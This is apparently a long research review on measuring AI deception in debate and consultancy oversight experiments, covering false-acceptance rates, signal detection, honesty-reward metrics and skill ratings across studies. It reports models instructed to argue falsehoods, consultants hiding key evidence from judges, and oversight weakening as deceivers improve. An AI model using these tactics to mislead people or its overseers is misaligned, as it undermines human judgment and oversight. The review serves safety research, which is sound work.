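Debate is a poor way to measure how persuasive a model is by itself, because the result also depends on its opponent. Suppose the false side wins 30% of debates between two copies of an old model and 30% between two copies of a new one. The new model might be far better at defending falsehoods, with the gain offset by its greater skill at exposing them. Experimenters could test this by matching the new model on the false side against the old one on the true side, or by running consultancies, in which a model argues to the judge without an opponent.

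*F* still includes judges who would have chosen the false answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by counting only cases in which a person had first disagreed with an AI's advice. It pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this advice came without argument, so the rates are weak evidence about debate, but the method can be used in any experiment that records the judge's answer beforehand.

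Without that record, a net improvement can hide a lot of deception. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. That rise could come from 28% of the initially wrong judges switching to the right answer while nobody was misled. It could also come from half of them switching to the right answer while 32% of the initially right judges switched to a wrong one. Carro and colleagues therefore tracked changes in both directions.

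### Separating discernment from trust

Judges might accept more falsehoods because they have become worse at telling true arguments from false ones, or because they have become more willing to believe any argument. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory. In this model, each consultant's case seems more or less credible to the judge. True cases seem more credible on average, but some false cases seem more credible than some true ones. The judge accepts any case that seems credible enough.

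*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide when to act, gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average credibility of true cases and that of false cases, measured in standard deviations. When *d′* is 0, the judge can't tell true cases from false ones. The criterion, *c*, is the judge's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The judge tends to accept cases when *c* is negative and reject them when it is positive. Both formulas assume that true and false cases vary in credibility by the same amount.

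Liu, Salvi and colleagues' rates give a *d′* of about 1.31 for Claude and 1.42 for human persuaders, with *c* at −0.55 and −0.33. People were slightly worse at telling when Claude was misleading them than when a human was, and more inclined to go along with Claude. Values of *c* can't be compared between experiments that count different cases. Berger and colleagues' pooled rates give a *c* of about +0.63, which would suggest that people resist persuasion, but they counted only people who had already disagreed with the AI.

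Presentation alone can move the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five AI models as overseers to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work, and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. Together, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail in the claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible overseer wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Naming the restaurants reduced these wrong rejections but did not eliminate them. (Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive response, so the sign of their *c* is reversed.) Evidence of each error was always visible, whereas in a consultancy the story is hidden.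 Human judges might also respond differently, trusting a confident, detailed argument more. Whether detail makes judges more suspicious or more trusting, a newer model that only writes at greater length could change *F* without any change in the judge's discernment.

*z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite, so the calculation fails when judges accept all or none of the answers on one side. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total. But the result then depends on the size of the experiment. If judges accept no false answers, the corrected *z*(*F*) is −1.98 when there are 20 false answers and −2.81 when there are 200.

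For debates, signal detection gives no information beyond accuracy. Since *H* = 1 − *F*, the two terms in *c* always cancel, so *c* is zero, and *d′* is accuracy on another scale.

### Confidence and reward

A judge who picks the false answer with 55% confidence and one who picks it with 95% confidence count equally towards *F*. Experimenters who collect probabilities can also report the share of all false-side sessions that end with the judge at least, say, 90% sure of the false answer. This is safer than reporting the average confidence of wrong verdicts, which can fall while deception grows. If a new model wins over many doubtful judges who would have resisted the old one, their low-confidence verdicts will lower the average.

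Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the judge's probabilities to ask whether honesty pays. Their agent score difference (ASD) is the reward an AI would get for arguing for the true answer minus the reward it would get for arguing for the false one:

ASD = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

Here *p*<sub>T</sub> is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the AI argue for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate sessions. If two identical debaters argue simultaneously, swapping their sides leaves the judge with the same transcript, so *p*<sub>F</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub> and the ASD again measures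 accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wanted a measure that blind trust couldn't inflate. A judge who always agrees with a usually truthful model will be accurate, but the ASD will be zero because the model would have scored just as well by lying.

In practice they replace the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and can't become infinite. For two answers, this version simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>), with a maximum of 2. They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debates scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancies between 0.28 and 0.37. Scoring the AI by whether it agreed with the judge's own unaided answer gave 1.24. This judge was therefore much easier to mislead after talking to a consultant than when it answered alone. It was a weak AI judge, and people may be harder to mislead.

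The benchmark also measures capability with the expected agent score. This averages the AI's rewards for the two answers, weighted by how often it would argue for each if it favoured the better-rewarded one. Plotting ASD against this score is meant to show whether honesty will still earn more reward than lying as models improve. But in a simultaneous debate, both numbers depend on the probability the judge assigns to the true answer, and once that is above 0.5, they rise together because of how they are calculated. A forecast therefore needs a measure of capability that doesn't depend on that probability.

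### Two consultants compared

Suppose experimenters test an older and a newer model as consultants, with the same questions and similar judges. Judges accept 70% of the older model's true answers and 40% of its false ones. For the newer model, the rates are 85% and 55%. To calculate the ASD, suppose the judges report these figures as their probabilities in every session.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Did deception grow? |
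|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate, *F* | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Acceptance of true answers, *H* | 0.70 | 0.85 | Not a measure of deception |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | No change |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.78 | 0.91 | No, judges tell true from false better |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.14 | −0.58 | Judges believe the model more readily |
| ASD, Brier version | 0.60 | 0.60 | No change |
| ASD, logarithmic version | 0.56 | 0.44 | Yes, honesty pays less |

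The newer model is more convincing whichever answer it defends. Both acceptance rates rise by 15 points, so the gains and losses cancel in accuracy and in the Brier version of the ASD.

The other measures differ because they stretch the scale in different places. *d′* uses the bell curve, where a step near the end counts for more than the same step near the middle. Moving from 0.70 to 0.85 adds 0.51 to *z*(*H*), while moving from 0.40 to 0.55 adds only 0.38 to *z*(*F*), so *d′* rises. The logarithmic ASD depends on ratios, and it falls because *F* grows by 38% and *H* by only 21%.

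Judges were more discerning with the newer model but no more accurate, because they trusted it too readily. With a *d′* of 0.91 and a neutral criterion, they would be right about 68% of the time instead of 65%. The older model's judges were already close to neutral, so they would gain almost nothing from a neutral criterion.

Which measure to forecast depends on the risk. For the risk that someone will instruct a model to mislead people, *F* is the right target, because it is the share of people who would end up believing the falsehood. Being more convincing when it is right doesn't make the model less harmful to those people. For the risk that training will teach a model to lie, the gap between the rewards for truth and falsehood matters more. Judges in this example still accept the newer model's true answers far more often than its false ones, so a consultant trained to win would usually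 do best by telling the truth. It would do better by lying only on questions where judges were more likely to accept the false answer.

The weakness of *F* as a target is that it could rise because the public trusts AI more, even if the models argue no better than before. Experimenters can rule this out by testing both models at the same time and randomly assigning judges to them. They should also publish *H* next to *F*, so that readers can see whether judges have become more trusting in general.

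### How many judgments it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in *F* from 0.40 to 0.55, at the usual 5% significance level, experimenters need about 173 independent judgments per model. A rise of only 5 points, from 0.40 to 0.45, takes about 1,530. The approximate formula is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*F*₁(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂(1 − *F*₂)] / (*F*₂ − *F*₁)²

The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a rise one-third as large takes about nine times as many. Only sessions where the model argues the false side count towards these totals, so an experiment that assigns the true side half the time needs twice as many sessions, about 350 per model for the larger rise and over 3,000 for the smaller one.

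Changes in *d′* are much harder to detect. Detecting the rise from 0.78 to 0.91 would take roughly 3,200 true-side and 3,200 false-side judgments per model. An experiment large enough to show that *F* rose could easily leave it unclear whether judges' discernment had improved or worsened.

Judgments aren't independent, because the same person usually judges several sessions and some people are more gullible than others. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, Claude tried to mislead each person about five times. If everyone had been equally gullible, the percentage of Claude's wrong answers that each person accepted would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. The actual standard deviation was 32 points, so the variance was nearly twice as large. With judges like these, an experiment that would need 173 independent judgments needs about 300.

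The same problem arises when judges share questions. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments on only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task in their main analysis. If a newer model happens to find an unusually persuasive misleading argument for one story, a hundred judgments about that story provide much less evidence of a general trend than one judgment about each of a hundred stories.

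Sample size also limits what a failed forecast can show. With 173 independent judgments per model, the margin of error on the change in *F* is about 10 points either way. If the experimenters measured no change, a true rise of 5 points would still be quite possible. With 1,530 judgments per model, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points, and measuring no change would be strong evidence against a 5-point rise.

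## What human judges get wrong when a model argues for a falsehood

When an AI consultant argued for a false answer, human judges believed it in 13% of sessions in one experiment and 63% in another. Researchers in this area usually report accuracy, but most also publish enough detail to calculate this false-acceptance rate.

### Early debates between human writers

The first experiments used arguments written by people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to read both arguments, look through the story and decide. In other rounds,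 they had the quotations without the arguments, or just the story.

Judges did best with the quotations alone, so the arguments gave no clear benefit. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted the arguments, but these judges were no more accurate than the rest.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, which added a round of rebuttals. The 16 judges had all done well in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could decline to answer.

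After the rebuttals, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%. When they saw quotations but no arguments, the figures were 74.8% and 17.5%. They chose the wrong answer about three percentage points more often with the arguments, a difference small enough to be chance.

The scoring rule for those verdicts favored abstaining when a judge was less than 60% sure. When Parrish and colleagues raised that threshold to 75%, judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals chose the wrong answer only 13.3% of the time, about as often as without them (13.7%). They also chose the right answer less often (64.7%). Some of the earlier wrong verdicts were probably weak hunches. An experiment that forces judges to choose would count those as successful deception.

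### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favourable conditions, with practised debaters and as many rounds as the judge wanted. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with people.

This ten-point gap understates how much having an opponent reduced deception, because about half of the consultants were arguing for the truth. Judges accepted the false answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, but only 16% of the time in debates.

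Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in both roles. Judges accepted its answer in 74% of the consultancies where it argued for the truth and 13% of those where it argued for the falsehood. In debates between two copies of GPT-4, the false side won 22% of the time. GPT-4's falsehoods therefore succeeded more often with an opponent than without one, but there were only about 38 false-side consultancies, so the difference could easily be chance.

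GPT-4 was a poor liar. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human consultants did, and it often repeated quotations. Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie could tell that it was arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggested that its training to be helpful and honest may have held it back, and that they might not have found the best prompt. The 13% is therefore a low estimate of how often GPT-4 could have misled these judges.

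### How consultants hid the evidence

Human consultants misled judges mainly by leaving out evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of them, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round (402 characters) than the two human debaters combined (362). A judge could therefore read plenty of genuine evidence and still miss the passage that answered the question. A few judges got it by questioning the consultant persistently, but the others did not know what to ask for. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote the missing passage.

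Judges misjudged debates for other reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other; a single verdict could have several causes. More skilled debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these errors, so Michael and colleagues expected debate to improve as debaters became more capable. They expected consultancy to get worse, because a more capable consultant would be better at hiding evidence.

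However, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their false-side debaters may also have underperformed, either by missing strong dishonest strategies or by giving up too easily. Reading the transcripts cannot settle this. An analyst can see what an honest debater failed to quote, because it is in the story. But to find an opportunity the liar missed, the analyst would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. The error analysis is therefore much better at finding the honest side's mistakes than the liar's, and the false side's 16% could rise with better liars.

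When judges of debates between people were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People usually have stronger opinions about vaccines and masks than about an obscure science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after three rounds with GPT-4o as either a consultant or two opposing debaters. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles.

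Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A reader might conclude from the second result that the consultant had little influence. In fact it had a great deal, but in both directions:

| GPT-4o as consultant | Sessions | Judge chose its answer beforehand | Judge chose its answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
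| Argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant persuaded about as many judges when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges became much more willing to agree with it (their signal detection criterion *c* fell from about 0 to −0.66) but hardly any better at telling when it was right (their sensitivity *d′* rose from 0.58 to 0.67).

Judges who accepted the scientific consensus were easier to mislead. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the share who chose that answer rose from 36% to 71% among these judges and from 42% to 53% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues did not test why. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on COVID-19 are also slower to trust an AI that cites scientific sources.

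GPT-4o won with the wrong answer far less often when it faced an opponent. The false side won 30% of debates, whereas judges accepted the wrong answer in 63% of the consultancies that argued for it. Judges who accepted the consensus switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics showed no clear difference between the two procedures.

Judges' confidence was also worse calibrated after consultancy than after debate. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average.

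Whether it was right or wrong, GPT-4o mostly argued about evidence and seldom tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. Judges therefore could not have spotted the false consultant by looking for emotional manipulation.

### Which judges changed their minds

Carro and colleagues used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each of their 507 participants only one topic. One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that the government had funded research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. The copy of Claude defending the true statement pointed out in its opening that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The copy defending the false one, which had not yet seen that opening, argued in its own, "You cannot ban something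 that doesn't functionally exist."

That argument was weak partly because the rules required Claude to defend each false statement as part of a larger falsehood, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Without that rule, Claude could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the ban. The experiment may therefore understate how well Claude could have argued for the false side.

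In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the false answer still won over 42% of judges. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two procedures differed most in how many people they moved from right to wrong:

| | Began right and switched to wrong | Began wrong and switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

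Debate corrected many more people than it misled, while consultancy corrected about as many as it misled. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving average accuracy.

Carro and colleagues group the consultancy results by the judge's prior belief, not by which side Claude argued for, so they give no false-acceptance rate, but it was probably high. Of the 41 people who began with the right answer, 18 switched to the wrong one. If Claude argued for each side equally often, about 20 of the 41 heard it argue for the wrong answer. A couple of the 18 may have switched after hearing it argue for the right answer, since judges in Rahman's study rejected a truthful consultant in about 10% of comparable sessions. Claude would then have persuaded about 16 of those 20 to give up a correct answer.

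The debate figures are less reliable than they look. Two other groups in the same study read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Among people who began with the right answer, 11% switched to the wrong one after the debate in both the main group and one of these groups, but 26% did in the other. The figure across all three groups was 16%. The main debate group also started with accuracy ten points below the consultancy group's, which gave it more room to improve, and the difference between their final accuracies could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

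People were easier to mislead when the falsehood fitted something they already believed. Before the debate or consultancy, Carro and colleagues asked each person about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among people who initially got the specific question right, 11 of the 29 who also had the general fact right switched to the wrong answer in consultancy, compared with 7 of the 12 who had the general fact wrong. These numbers are small, and Rahman's sceptics, who also rejected mainstream views, were harder to mislead. Whether a lie fits a person's beliefs may matter more than whether those beliefs are generally accurate.

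### Confidence and voting

Carro and colleagues found that relying only on confident judges and asking several people each help a supervisor avoid deception to some extent. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. But only 28% of judges were that confident.

To test voting, the researchers sorted 216 people who had judged debates alone into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, so the false answer still won in more than a third of groups. Voting can cancel out mistakes that people make separately, but it can't help when the same argument misleads most of the group.

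Discussion did not improve accuracy. When 127 people talked about the debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A person misled by a debater may leave such a discussion more confident in the same false belief.

### AI judges make different mistakes

Using AI models as judges would make measuring deception much cheaper, and Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 such experiments. The models often answered correctly before any debate or consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. After debates, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

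The researchers then instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about each topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy with the wrong belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas the accuracy of people with the wrong belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21% when it had the wrong belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% when it had the right one.

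Some of this may be role-play, since the models had instructions to answer from their assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that debate helps mainly by supplying facts a judge lacks and that the models had few to learn.

The order of the arguments also affected small models' accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, without any assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

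AI judges are a poor guide to which falsehoods people will believe, even when they are given human profiles. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants, and agreed with the participants' verdicts in only about two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy might still make them useful supervisors.

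### A quiz with money at stake

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, first published in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also included 180 people who took the quiz without any persuasion. They chose the wrong answer 30% of the time.

People chose the wrong answer about 45% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 38% of the time when a paid human persuader did. Without a persuader, they chose it about 30% of the time. Claude therefore raised the rate of wrong answers by 15 percentage points, about twice the 8-point increase from human persuaders. People would have given two-thirds of the wrong answers in the Claude group even without talking to it.

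Claude also raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, by 12 points compared with 8. In a follow-up experiment with a partly different set of questions, DeepSeek v3 raised the share of wrong answers from 25% to 42% when it argued for them.

People gradually learned to resist Claude's falsehoods. Their acceptance of its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not clearly change. Liu and colleagues also found that people followed Claude's side 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way.

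This learning depended on Claude misleading people about half the time. Users of an assistant that is nearly always right would have few chances to catch it in a falsehood, so its occasional falsehoods might fool them more often than Claude's fooled people in the quiz.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found a similar result outside a quiz. They asked 2,724 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief when it argued for the theory as effectively as it lowered belief when it argued against it. The standard version gave very similar results. People rated the AI more highly, and came to trust AI more, when it had promoted the conspiracy.

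In all these one-sided conversations, the AI moved people towards falsehoods about as easily as towards the truth. Truth had a clearer advantage when an opponent could reply.

### Why these results do not form a trend

Each study measures how far one model could mislead one group of judges when it was instructed to argue for a falsehood. The results are enough to show that people are vulnerable to such a model and to compare consultancy with debate, but they don't show how often the model would mislead people without being told to, or whether later models will be better at it.

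| Study and arguer | Judges choosing the false answer beforehand or alone | Judges accepting it from a consultant or persuader | Debates won by the false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% | 40% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 37% before debate, 39% before consultancy | 63% | 30% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 45% | No debates |
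| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | 25% | 42% | No debates |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% before debate | Not reported | 42% |

Compared with the judges' answers before the debates, the false side lost 28 points with GPT-4, 7 with GPT-4o and 16 with Claude Opus 4.5. It therefore did best with GPT-4o, and there is no steady trend across the models. The false side's win rate, in the last column, does rise with each newer model, from 22% with GPT-4 to 30% with GPT-4o and 42% with Claude Opus 4.5, but it doesn't account for differences in the judges' initial answers.

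The questions also changed, from hidden stories to COVID-19 to new technology, which alone can change the results. The human persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz succeeded with 35% of their wrong answers. When the researchers left out the forecasting questions to make a fair comparison with DeepSeek, the persuaders' success rate fell to 28%. If the researchers had tested a different model on each set of questions, the seven-point difference would have looked like a difference in deceptive skill.

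Only Michael and colleagues compared arguers of clearly different skill on the same kind of question. With experienced human debaters instead of GPT-4, false acceptances in consultancy were higher (40% versus 13%), but the false side won fewer debates (16% versus 22%). They took this as a hint of what more capable AI would do. But the human debaters also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than skill. For example, they had not been trained to be honest assistants.

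Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts who had prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. These experiments tested persuasion about issues rather than acceptance of false answers, so they cannot replace the missing comparison.

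None of these studies randomly assigned judges to several generations of models debating the same questions. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their comparison between Claude and DeepSeek. Khan and colleagues came closer by comparing debaters of different strengths within one study. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, so others could test a later model alongside Claude Opus 4.5 on their 100 pairs of statements.

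## Whether false arguments gain as debaters get stronger

A few researchers have compared weaker and stronger models on the same questions, mostly with AI judges, to find out whether falsehoods win more often as debaters improve. In debates, the true side's lead over the false side either grew with the debaters' skill or stayed about the same. When models argued without an opponent, greater skill helped the false side more.

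### How to read a skill rating

A debater that wins 60% of its debates may be skilled or may have had weak opponents. Elo ratings account for the strength of the opponents. A computer adjusts every debater's rating until the differences between ratings predict the actual win rates as closely as possible.

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so analysts set one debater's rating to zero. The ratings also depend on the judge, because another judge would produce different win rates.

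Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue twice, swapping sides. The average win rates give each debater an overall rating without an answer key. With the answer key, the researchers could also rate each debater separately on the true side (*T*) and the false side (*F*). The difference, *T* − *F*, is the truth advantage. The Elo formula converts it into a predicted judge accuracy for debates between two copies of the same model. An advantage of 200 points predicts 76% accuracy, and about 346 points predicts 88%.

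A model's truth advantage can grow even while it gets better at defending falsehoods. Suppose an old model has a true-side rating of 60 and a false-side rating of 20, and a new model has ratings of 250 and 100:

| True side | False side | Debates won by the false side |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 44% |
| New model | New model | 30% |
| Old model | New model | 56% |
| New model | Old model | 21% |

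The third row shows that the new model is the better liar, because its falsehoods beat the old model's honest arguments more than half the time. From the first two rows alone, deception would seem to have declined.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four AI models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo. Some debaters wrote several versions of each argument, and an AI scorer that had not read the story kept the most persuasive one. Others revised their arguments after another model criticised them. The underlying model mattered most, and choosing among drafts helped more than revising them.

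With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was largest for the most skilled debaters. Copies of the same model then debated each other on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, so the false side won less often.

Debaters assigned a false answer may have argued for it less well than they could have. Chat models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers. If stronger models recognise more often that their side is wrong and therefore argue less firmly, judges would become more accurate even if honest debaters were no better at refuting false arguments.

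More skilled debaters also used more genuine quotations. In a separate test, AI judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when debaters could only quote. Some of the benefit of skilled debaters may come from showing the judge more of the hidden story. That part of the benefit would disappear when the judge can already see everything.

In the main human trial, 21 judges decided debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the best of 16 drafts. The false side won 12% of these debates. Human judges made more mistakes when the debaters were weaker ones based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. This fits the result with AI judges, but the weaker debaters argued about different questions, and that alone could have changed the error rate.

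AI judges' ratings of the debaters also poorly predicted how well human judges would do. The ratings were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human judges did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were rated 139 points apart, but better with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As Khan and colleagues selected more heavily for persuasive arguments, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the AI judge became less accurate. The researchers suggest that chat models had already learned to defend right answers well, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. But selecting arguments in much the same way helped the true side more in debates, so having an opponent must also have mattered.

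People judging GPT-4-Turbo as a consultant were wrong 22% of the time. They did about as well with truthful consultants as in debates, so if they accepted 88% of the true answers, they must have accepted about 32% of the false ones. Judges therefore accepted GPT-4-Turbo's false answers more often than plain GPT-4's in Michael and colleagues' study when there was no opponent (32% against 13%), but less often when there was one (12% against 22%). However, the two studies used different judges, prompts and questions, and the sample for GPT-4 was small.

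### Questions where nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether the truth advantage also grows on other kinds of questions. They rated five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the debates.

All five debaters did better when arguing the true side. On tasks with a hidden article, this advantage grew slightly with skill, but much less clearly than in Khan's study. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, the advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with skill.

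This was a weak test of whether lies are harder to tell than to refute. Each debater made a single opening statement without seeing the other's, so neither could refute the other. The judge was also as capable as the best debaters and could have worked out many of the answers itself. The judge may also have favoured its own family of models, since GPT-3.5 received lower ratings than its general ability would suggest.

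### Separate ratings for deceivers and overseers

Engels and colleagues rated each model twice, once as a deceiver and once as an overseer, to see how the two skills change with general ability. Leaving aside the flat stretches at either end, their fitted lines are

*E*<sub>G</sub> = *a*<sub>G</sub> + *m*<sub>G</sub>*g* for the overseer

*E*<sub>H</sub> = *a*<sub>H</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>*g* for the deceiver

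where *g* is general ability and each slope *m* shows how much a gain in general ability improves performance in that role.

One test was the party game Mafia. One of six players is secretly the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night. By day, the survivors discuss who it might be and vote someone out. Models with greater general ability played both roles better, but the improvement was larger in catching the liar as villagers than in lying as the Mafia.

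The Mafia result is less reassuring for human judges, who don't improve when a new model comes out. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1, the deceiver's is 0.5, and both start with equal ratings. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer moves 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. If only the deceiver gains them, the overseer falls 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. The result is therefore encouraging for oversight by AIs that improve along with the models they watch, but a person judging alone would win less often as the deceivers improved.

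For debate, Engels and colleagues counted the judge as the overseer and both debaters as deceivers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, more capable judges did better, but debaters' capability made no difference to how well they did. Results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles. On a fourth dataset, BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role.

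The flat line for debaters covers both the true and false sides, so models could have become better liars without changing it if they also became more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Forecasting deception would require a separate rating for the false side.

Engels and colleagues also estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% of the time in Mafia when the deceiver was 400 points ahead in general ability and intermediate models helped to bridge the gap. Debate's higher rate partly reflects its higher baseline, since a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, whereas players who act at random in Mafia almost never win.

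### When a critic helps the judge

Experiments with more recent models give some idea of when a stronger debater helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model read the problem and everything the proposer and critic had written, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only from the proposer.

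Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. In these three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic made no clear difference in the other two.

The debater's lead over the judge in solving problems did not predict whether the critic would help. The critic helped when the debater was Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 74% of the programming problems while its judge solved 65%, a gap of 9 points. It didn't help when the debater was Qwen3.5-35B, even though the gap was 13 points (65% against 52%).

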